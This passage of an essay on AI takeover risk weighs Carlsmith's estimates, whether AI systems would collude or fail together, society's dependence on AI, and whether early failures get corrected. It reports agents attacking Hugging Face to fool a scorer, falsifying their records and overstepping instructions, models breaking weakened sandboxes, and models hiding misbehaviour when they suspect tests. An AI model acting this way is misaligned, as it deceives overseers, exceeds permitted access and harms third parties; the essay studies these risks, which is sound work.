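| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

His original estimate was therefore about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10 per cent.

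Carlsmith had doubts about the third premise partly because training strongly against visible power-seeking might do much to prevent it. He also expected testing to reveal many problems, unless systems hid them. He gave the fifth premise only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control.

He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. When he tried his lowest and highest plausible figures for each premise, the total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

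The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. AI agents plan over many steps, they have outdone mathematicians on famous problems, and companies are spending enormous sums to improve them. Setting both premises at 100 per cent and leaving the other four unchanged would give an overall probability of about 10 per cent.

A common objection is that dividing an argument into many steps can make its overall probability misleadingly low, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the estimate. Ten steps rated at 90 per cent each give an estimate of only about 35 per cent, even if every step is almost certainly true.

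People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Somebody thinking about today's world might give the fifth premise a probability of 10 per cent, which would reduce Carlsmith's total to 1.3 per cent. But the premise applies to a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. In that world, developers would have failed to prevent the problem and governments to contain it, so a much higher figure might be reasonable.

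A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith thought he should probably add a percentage point or two to his estimate for other kinds of power-seeking. He left out harm that involves no power-seeking, such as a breakdown in a society that can no longer manage without AI.

To check for these biases, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with only three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product was again about 5 per cent. This is only modest reassurance, since he already knew the longer version's answer and admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also observed that using fewer premises can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

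Thorstad's criticism applies mainly to the third and fourth premises, which rely on instrumental convergence. A reader persuaded by it might halve both probabilities, which would reduce the total from about 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent if the first two premises are granted. The fifth premise would still be among the hardest to judge. Carlsmith counts the combined effect of all the systems that seek power, so the premise does not require any single system to defeat humanity.

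## Would many AI systems fail or act together?

Many power-seeking AI systems could have little combined effect if they worked against one another. Companies and governments will own many different systems and use some of them to guard against the rest. If one bank's AI tried to rob a rival bank, the rival's AI would have good reason to catch it. AI systems with different owners might therefore keep one another in check, much as European countries long prevented any one of them from ruling the continent.

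In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky called this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI. But he did not think the objection would hold if the AIs had different aims from people and were willing to cooperate against people. The outcome would then depend on how many AIs there were in total, and what they controlled, compared with people.

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay on AI aims suggests that AIs with different owners might end up on the same side, partly because developers everywhere use similar training methods, which may accidentally produce similar aims. For example, systems from several companies might all learn to seek records of human approval.

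However, AI systems with similar aims would not always be allies. Two people who each want to be the richest person in the world are rivals. If each hospital's ordering agent aimed to keep reported shortages low at its own hospital, the agents would compete for the same medicine. They would have more reason to cooperate if they all aimed to keep the national count low, or if the same inspector threatened to replace them all.

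Karnofsky's other reason is that AIs with quite different aims might agree to defeat humanity together, then divide up the world or fight over it. He thinks they might find it easier to check and enforce agreements with one another than with people. The blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes an ideal version, in which the AIs read each other's code and negotiate. They then all adopt a single set of aims that gives each at least as much as it could expect to win by fighting.

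Human-level AIs from rival companies may be unable to coordinate by reading each other's intentions, because the companies keep their models secret and a model consists of billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand. Companies will also look for signs that their own systems are making deals with a competitor's. Copies of one model can coordinate more easily, because each can guess what the others will do from what it would do itself.

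A balance of power may also protect only those strong enough to be part of it. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, a forum discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's views, pointed out that rival European countries still divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America. Native Americans would have been wrong to rely on that rivalry for protection. The comparison is imperfect, because those countries already had land and armies, while AIs will start out on computers that people own. The rivalry also sometimes helped weaker countries. Siam stayed independent partly because it lay between British and French colonies.

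### Safeguards with a shared weakness

AIs act together when they coordinate their actions to bring about a common result. They can also fail together without any contact if they share a flaw, as the hospitals' ordering agents did. Rivalry between owners doesn't prevent this if their systems have the same flaw.

Shared weaknesses matter for safeguards too, because developers use several at once in the hope that one will work when another does not. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a shared cause that defeats all three, such as an AI that has learned to behave well whenever it detects a test. The chance that all three fail is then:

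0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051

This is about 5 per cent, 50 times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so adding safeguards with the same weakness hardly helps.

| Safeguards | Chance of a shared cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.1% |

Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal that they can fail together. Each would fail about 14.5 per cent of the time, counting both kinds of failure. An engineer who assumed the failures were independent would multiply the three rates and get a 0.3 per cent chance of all three failing, about a seventeenth of the true risk.

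In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined whether real safety techniques share weaknesses of this kind. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI ability, collusion between AIs, or AIs that only pretend to share people's aims.

Three of the techniques are easy to add to the way companies already train AI. In one, people rate a model's answers; in another, an AI rates them against written principles; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that these techniques share five of the seven failure conditions, largely because all three rely on the same basic training process. They also found that six of the seven techniques could fail if a model learned a dangerous general lesson from its safety training, as the agent in the coin game did from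 its ordinary training.

Other techniques share fewer failure conditions. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which may expose an AI that is only pretending to be well-behaved. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. A deceptive model might defeat representation engineering, but collusion between AIs would not affect it. Dung and Mai count only one failure condition that the two techniques share. As far as they knew, nobody had yet built debate into a leading model.

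A second safeguard can reduce risk more than a more reliable one would if it fails independently of the first. If a company's first safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time, a second that fails in exactly the same cases adds nothing. One that fails 30 per cent of the time, but independently, reduces the chance that both fail to 3 per cent.

Dung and Mai reached their judgements by reasoning about each technique, not by experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory. They left out monitoring and other measures that limit the harm a misaligned system can do, and those measures may fail for different reasons. They counted a condition as a failure condition for a technique if it gave the technique any significant chance of failing, so their results do not show how often several techniques would fail at once.

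### How alike different models' mistakes are

Experiments can measure shared failure more directly. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test of 48 versions of a program, which AI agents wrote using various models and programming languages. Researchers ran the versions on a million inputs. If the faults had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together on about 115 inputs. They failed together on 429, 3.7 times as many. Failures were still rare, and 27 of the versions never failed.

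AI systems resemble each other more closely in their forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human range comes from an earlier study and AI companies have since replaced the AI models tested.

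A standard formula converts such correlations into the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

independent forecasters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of forecasters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents spread across different models about 2.2. Adding more agents would not help much, since at a correlation of 0.40 even a million would be worth only 2.5.

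Buying models from several companies makes a system safer, but by less than you might expect from the number of companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The result depended heavily on which models the researchers combined. Companies train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on the same underlying model, so the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they have different faults.

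The most accurate models may also make the most similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were accurate or if they came from the same developer. Some of this overlap may be harmless, since some wrong answers are nearly right and better models may tend to choose those. But hospitals and banks will usually want the most accurate models, so they may end up with similar ones even if each chooses independently.

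In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to detect such similarities in advance. They collected answers to 100 open-ended questions from 38 models, then measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together instead of separately. Texts with a similar structure compress better together. Models whose answers differed more by this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. The relationship was modest, but it held when the researchers allowed for the models' ability and for similarity of meaning. When groups of five models voted, groups chosen for variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of equal ability.

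*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that using different models cannot help if they all rely on the same bad information. A hospital might have one company's AI order its supplies and another company's AI check the orders. If both use the same stock records, and those records wrongly show full shelves, both AIs will miss the shortage.

These results suggest that simultaneous mistakes are likely enough to plan for, even among rival systems. They are weaker evidence that the systems would pursue the same aim or help each other achieve it, since two models can give the same wrong answer on a test just because both learned from the same misleading web page.

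### The attack on Hugging Face

Hundreds of AI agents helped each other in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of their behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

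OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software by using one particular flaw. The test's creators did not mean to set impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Although OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, they discussed some of the tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed.

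About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took control of some of the company's computers and copied private data.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the investigators as saying that nearly all of the agents' effort went into this problem.

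The check did not exist, and as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have earned full marks by handing in the answers they already had. The agents had based their belief in the check on a published description of the test, then repeated that belief to one another. Hundreds of them acted together because they shared this mistake, and consulting more of them only reinforced it.

The agents divided up the work. One of them issued about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others passed on parts of theirs. They were sometimes poorly organised. For example, one agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead.

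Some agents also helped the group to their own disadvantage. They ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One agent agreed to end its run early when others urged it to, although it could have continued for much longer. It reasoned that the value of continuing was "maybe already near zero", because it expected the scorer to fail it anyway. Agents in that position had little to lose. But others shared discoveries that could not benefit themselves, or passed on their work as their own runs ended, and some described this as altruistic.

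Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in and very few refused. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions. One continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another judged the activity malicious and stayed out. A third kept using stolen access but avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines. An agent that wanted to email a real researcher dropped the idea when another objected on ethical grounds. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions, mostly in small trials and apparently to deceive the scorer rather than people.

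### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They believe these cover just over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They could not run further tests on the main model involved. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors, so their counts of how many agents had a particular motive are less certain than the overall scale of the attack.

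The 90 per cent figure applies only to agents that had already found the message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never used it, and those that did had usually received an impossible task. The investigation therefore cannot show what proportion of all the agents would have joined the attack if they had known about it. It also did not cover how the agents came to behave like this.

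OpenAI's partial explanation is that it had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During that training, some agents learned to communicate in ways OpenAI had not intended, and were sometimes rewarded for it. The agents' willingness to cooperate thus seems to have come partly from their shared training, as Karnofsky's first reason would suggest, and they did not need to negotiate a treaty or read each other's code.

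These agents had unusually little reason to compete. About 95 per cent were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They faced the same test and the same imagined scorer, and one agent could pass without making another fail. Agents that traded shares for rival banks would have much more to lose by sharing what they knew. The incident is therefore good evidence that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale, and do serious harm, without hostility, but not that they would cooperate with systems from other developers.

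It also does not show that the agents shared a lasting aim. They worked together for a few days to pass a test, and activity fell sharply when many of them stopped running on 12 July. An alliance against humanity would have to last much longer, and its members would have to agree on how to use the power they gained.

This is less reassuring the fewer different models people use. Tieman and Markou cite the incident as an example of how a population of nearly identical agents "can fail as one". If a country's hospitals, banks and power companies all ran copies of one or two models, cooperation among one developer's agents would be enough to meet condition (5), that many systems fail or act at once, even without contact with a rival's agents.

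## Could a society that relies on AI stop using it?

If copies of one or two AI models ran a country's hospitals, banks and power companies and all began to fail, the obvious response would be to switch them off. That would solve the problem only if people were able to do it, somebody was willing to accept the disruption, and the work could still get done afterwards. Many people think AI is fairly safe because people control the electricity that computers need, but that safety depends on the same three conditions.

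### Shutting the systems down

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the experimental model behind most of the agents involved, and restricted researchers' access to it. A developer can do this fairly easily while it holds the only copies, but it cannot recall a model that it has published for anyone to download.

The developer also has to control its own computers. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI reported that by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on a group of its machines. The company could still deactivate the model, but staff might need permissions of that kind to shut a system down.

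The deactivated model was for research and had no customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for most of the other agents, had already been released to the public and stayed in use. Its smaller part in the attack may explain why it wasn't deactivated too, but a system that nobody relies on is also easier to switch off.

### Who would pay for stopping

By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year".

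A company that stops using AI pays for it immediately, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a bank sees a warning sign that has a 2 per cent chance of leading to £10 billion of damage, of which the bank would bear £1 billion. Stopping its AI system for a week costs £50 million. The expected damage to everyone is £200 million, so the bank ought to stop. But its own expected loss is only £20 million, so it saves money by carrying on. If it stopped at every such warning, 49 stoppages out of 50 would prove unnecessary, and managers might soon start ignoring the warnings.

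AI companies have a similar problem because they compete with one another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory would only change which laboratory was in the lead.

### How much people already rely on AI

The best figures on how much code AI writes come from AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for his company in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. At Google the share was 75 per cent, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, and engineers still had to approve the code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that nobody has measured the share for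 the whole industry. In one survey, programmers and their managers estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

AI directs much less of the work than it writes. Anthropic began publishing measures of this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By its count, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

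The amount of code AI writes may make it harder to stop using AI than any loss of skill, since engineers who have stopped writing code can presumably start again. Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, although the company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose a team can maintain as much code as it could write by hand in ten years. If AI writes eight times as fast, the team will pass that limit in 15 months. If it then loses the AI, it will have more code than it can maintain, even if everyone still knows how to program. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

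Figures for other fields are older and less informative, because they measure adoption, which can be high where dependence is low. A bank that uses AI to summarise emails counts the same as one that could no longer detect fraud without it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent of British financial firms were using AI, but only 2 per cent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses that year, more than double the previous year's number. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In medicine, the study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions did not establish how many would struggle without it.

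A few companies supply much of this AI. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two of them receive 70 per cent of what businesses spend on AI for coding. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, examined 1,990 recent proposals to change publicly available software and found that 16.9 per cent carried a mark left by Anthropic's Claude Code, more than for all other agents combined. The true share may be higher, because some ways of accepting a change remove the mark.

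### Doctors without their AI assistant

The best-known evidence that people lose skills by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) examined how well doctors did without AI once they had become used to it.

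Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 60 patients in every 1,000 (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 105).

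Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) mentions a possible mechanism from another study, in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when AI was marking growths for them.

But Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors at random to use AI or work without it, so something else may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it, but the effect remained after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too, and points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that found no other direct evidence of such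 skill loss among clinicians, adds that the time of year might have mattered. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), another specialist, Venet Osmani, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths doctors missed may mainly have been the less dangerous ones.

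A later Norwegian trial is more encouraging. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
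| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Norwegian trial therefore comes closer to testing what happens when people switch AI off. However, the AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period.

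Learning with AI may even help. In a study of only six doctors, trainees who had learned with it did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

All these doctors had learned to do the examination themselves. A hospital that stopped training people to do a job would have a much harder problem, because its newer staff would have no earlier skill to recover.

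### When shared software fails

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers that used its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Some hospitals postponed operations. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up. By 25 July about 97 per cent of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online.

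Rival AI services can also fail together because they share a supplier. On 18 November 2025 an error at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. A database change had doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare used to detect automated visitors, and the software that read it crashed. Engineers at first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic in about three hours by returning to an earlier version of the file, and fixed the remaining problems within six.

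In both cases people recovered quickly because they could see that something was wrong, find the cause and go back to a version that worked. A system that pursues an unintended aim could make all three harder. A crashed computer shows an error screen, but the hospital ordering agent kept producing excellent figures while patients died. A faulty file doesn't hide the evidence, but the Hugging Face agents ran small trials of falsifying their records, which affected over 7 per cent of the transcripts investigators examined. And if an AI learned the wrong aim in training, earlier versions may have it too.

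### AI that checks AI

People need to know what an AI system is doing before they can decide whether to switch it off, and they increasingly rely on AI to tell them. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 240,000 tokens a day would need about 43 working years to read them all.

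The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had taken part in the attack. These copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One copy missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for a while.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. One copy of the model summarised this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy to check the summary, it replied that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

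Wijk and colleagues found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They believe a person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, though they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

Software companies have a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision after firms adopted AI agents. This suggests that people were still checking the work, which is partly reassuring, but it also gives firms a reason to automate the checks. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the company's code. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website, so it is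 useful alongside other checks but would be a poor replacement for them.

Ajeya Cotra told the podcast 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more in their safety work. She said that checking everything the AI does slows the work down, but people who don't check everything may give AI the power to take over. She thinks developers need to find out when they can safely rely on its results. Another company's model might check a model's work better than a copy of that model would, although models from different companies also tend to make some of the same mistakes.

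### Backups, competitors and the power grid

There are good reasons to think people can manage this dependence. Firms already prepare for computer failures, and many hospitals went back to paper during the CrowdStrike outage. Competition also helps, because a company that distrusts one coding assistant can often switch to another within days, which gives suppliers a reason to fix their faults. But switching would not help if the rival system had the same flaw, or if people needed to stop using that kind of AI altogether.

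Electricity is the best example of a dependence people have learned to live with. Hospitals keep backup generators, and grid operators plan how to restart a grid that has shut down, using power stations that can start without outside electricity. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, and engineers had restored nearly all of it by the next morning.

Grid operators could do this because they had kept the equipment and the trained staff, which cost money even in years without a blackout. A company that replaces its staff with AI to save money has a financial reason not to keep some of them on as a reserve. Regulators could require it to keep a reserve, as they require hospitals to have backup power.

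The reserve of supplies or trained workers a society would need depends on the job. Suppose a country needs 400 buyers to order its essential drugs without AI, but it has only 100, and training 300 more takes 90 days. It has enough drugs in stock for 30 days. Those 100 buyers can obtain a quarter of what patients need, so the rest must come from stock, which runs out after 40 days, 50 days before the new buyers are ready. The country could close this gap by keeping 68 days' stock instead of 30, or 267 trained buyers instead of 100. Either might be expensive, but it would be far better than running out of drugs.

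### Signs that recovery is out of reach

The clearest test would be a drill in which an organisation switched off its AI and tried to keep essential services running. One failed drill would show only that one organisation was unprepared. It would be much more serious if hospitals, power companies and food suppliers all failed, could not rebuild their staff before their reserves ran out, and could not get help from abroad because other countries were in the same position.

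Drills should also involve several industries at once, because each may be relying on another to recover first. For example, a power company might need the telephone network to coordinate its repairs, while the telephone company needs electricity to restart the AI that runs its network. Each could have a sensible plan for its own failure, but neither plan would work if both failed together.

Two other findings would be just as worrying. One would be that some AI systems kept running after their owners had ordered a shutdown and cut off the systems' access. The other would be that nobody could check even a small sample of an AI's reports about its own behaviour without asking a similar AI.

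AI's share of the work is a poor substitute for such tests. A company where AI writes 80 per cent of the code might manage without it for months, while a hospital that uses AI for only 5 per cent of its work could be in trouble within days if that work includes ordering all its drugs.

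## Would early failures lead to correction in time?

AI failures are much less dangerous if they happen while people can still manage without the systems that fail. Optimists expect failures to come this early, when systems are not yet very capable and misbehave clumsily, so that people notice and developers fix the next ones. Air travel became safe in much this way, as investigators traced crashes to their causes and manufacturers then removed those causes.

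AI companies have already corrected some serious faults. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes a study in which the evaluation group Transluce simulated 690,853 users in distress. OpenAI's GPT-4o explicitly endorsed suicide in 2 per cent of cases, but the leading developers' current models never did. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82 per cent of chats, compared with about 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Platformer attributes the improvement partly to lawsuits over users' deaths.

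Companies can also learn from one another's failures. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the disclosure prompted the company to search its own records, where it found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. Anthropic published the cases and encouraged other companies to check their own records.

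The search also showed how easily a company can overlook a failure. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The model had believed it was in a simulation and had no obvious reason to hide what it did, yet Anthropic found the incident only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using a simple filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found nothing else as serious.

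### Fewer failures, or better hidden ones

In his 2022 Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he would be much less worried if he expected developers to notice dangerous aims and adjust their training until the aims disappeared. He doubted this would happen because a system that can deceive people will tend to hide whatever developers are looking for. He compared the problem to detecting a coup, since officers planning one have every reason to seem loyal.

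He imagined developers catching early systems in a deception and penalising them for it. The systems then seem honest, and companies use them everywhere. Some cause new kinds of trouble, such as embezzling money, so developers train them not to embezzle. This solves some of the problem but also favours systems that embezzle without getting caught. Switching off the offenders has a similar effect, because the systems that stay in use are the ones nobody has caught. Accidents become rarer, and most people conclude that AI is getting safer.

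Suppose a system misbehaves 100 times a month, and monitors catch 80 of these failures. Its developer retrains it, and the next month the monitors catch only 8.

| Failures in a month | Before retraining | After, if training removed the cause | After, if training taught concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Missed | 20 | 2 | 92 |

Suppose training reduces the misbehaviour a developer sees by 90 per cent. The system may now misbehave a tenth as often, or it may misbehave as often as before and hide it better. The developer would see the same improvement either way. Real training would probably produce some of each.

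Karnofsky expected many warnings, including some failed takeover attempts, but thought they would be hard to interpret while companies were racing to sell very useful systems. He also left aside special precautions, such as the recent attempts to stop a model from learning to hide its cheating.

His argument is weaker when monitors miss very few failures, because concealment then rarely works. A company that could catch 99 of every 100 failures would have much more reason to believe that a drop in detected failures was a real improvement than it would if it caught only 80.

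### Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI system can reach, to see whether its models would exploit the weakness. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5, the model that had attacked a real software project in July. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

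The hopeful argument predicts this kind of improvement. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar result for a pre-release version, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of cases.

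Anthropic may have trained the model to respect the sandbox. A more capable model would also be better at recognising an artificial situation, so it could have become more suspicious that it was being tested without behaving differently as a result. Or the model may have stayed inside the sandbox because it suspected a test. The 3.1 per cent figure fits either explanation.

A simple calculation shows how much suspicion could hide. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. Then:

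failure rate in tests = share of runs without suspicion × failure rate in those runs

If the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of runs, it could break out in 78 per cent of the remaining runs, twice Mythos 5's 39 per cent, and still score 3.1 per cent overall.

However, a model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a measure that comes closer to capturing whether a model acts on it. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did. Mythos 5.2 scored above the threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. If the 43 per cent figure also applied to the sandbox test, the failure rate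 without suspicion would be only about 5.4 per cent, so suspicion could explain very little of the fall from 39 per cent.

Neither result estimates how Mythos 5.2 behaves in ordinary use, because the figures for suspicion come from different tests. But the comparison with Opus 5.5 is mildly encouraging. Suspicion affected Opus 5.5's choices less often, but the model broke out of the sandbox at almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2. If suspicion were the main reason for good behaviour, we would expect Opus 5.5 to do noticeably worse.

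Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up to July's attack, but the same uncertainty affects this result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the summer's incidents had made it less confident in its own assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may suspect they are being tested more often than the company believes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a critic of such assessments, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk from Mythos 5.2 was still low.

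### How to find out which it is

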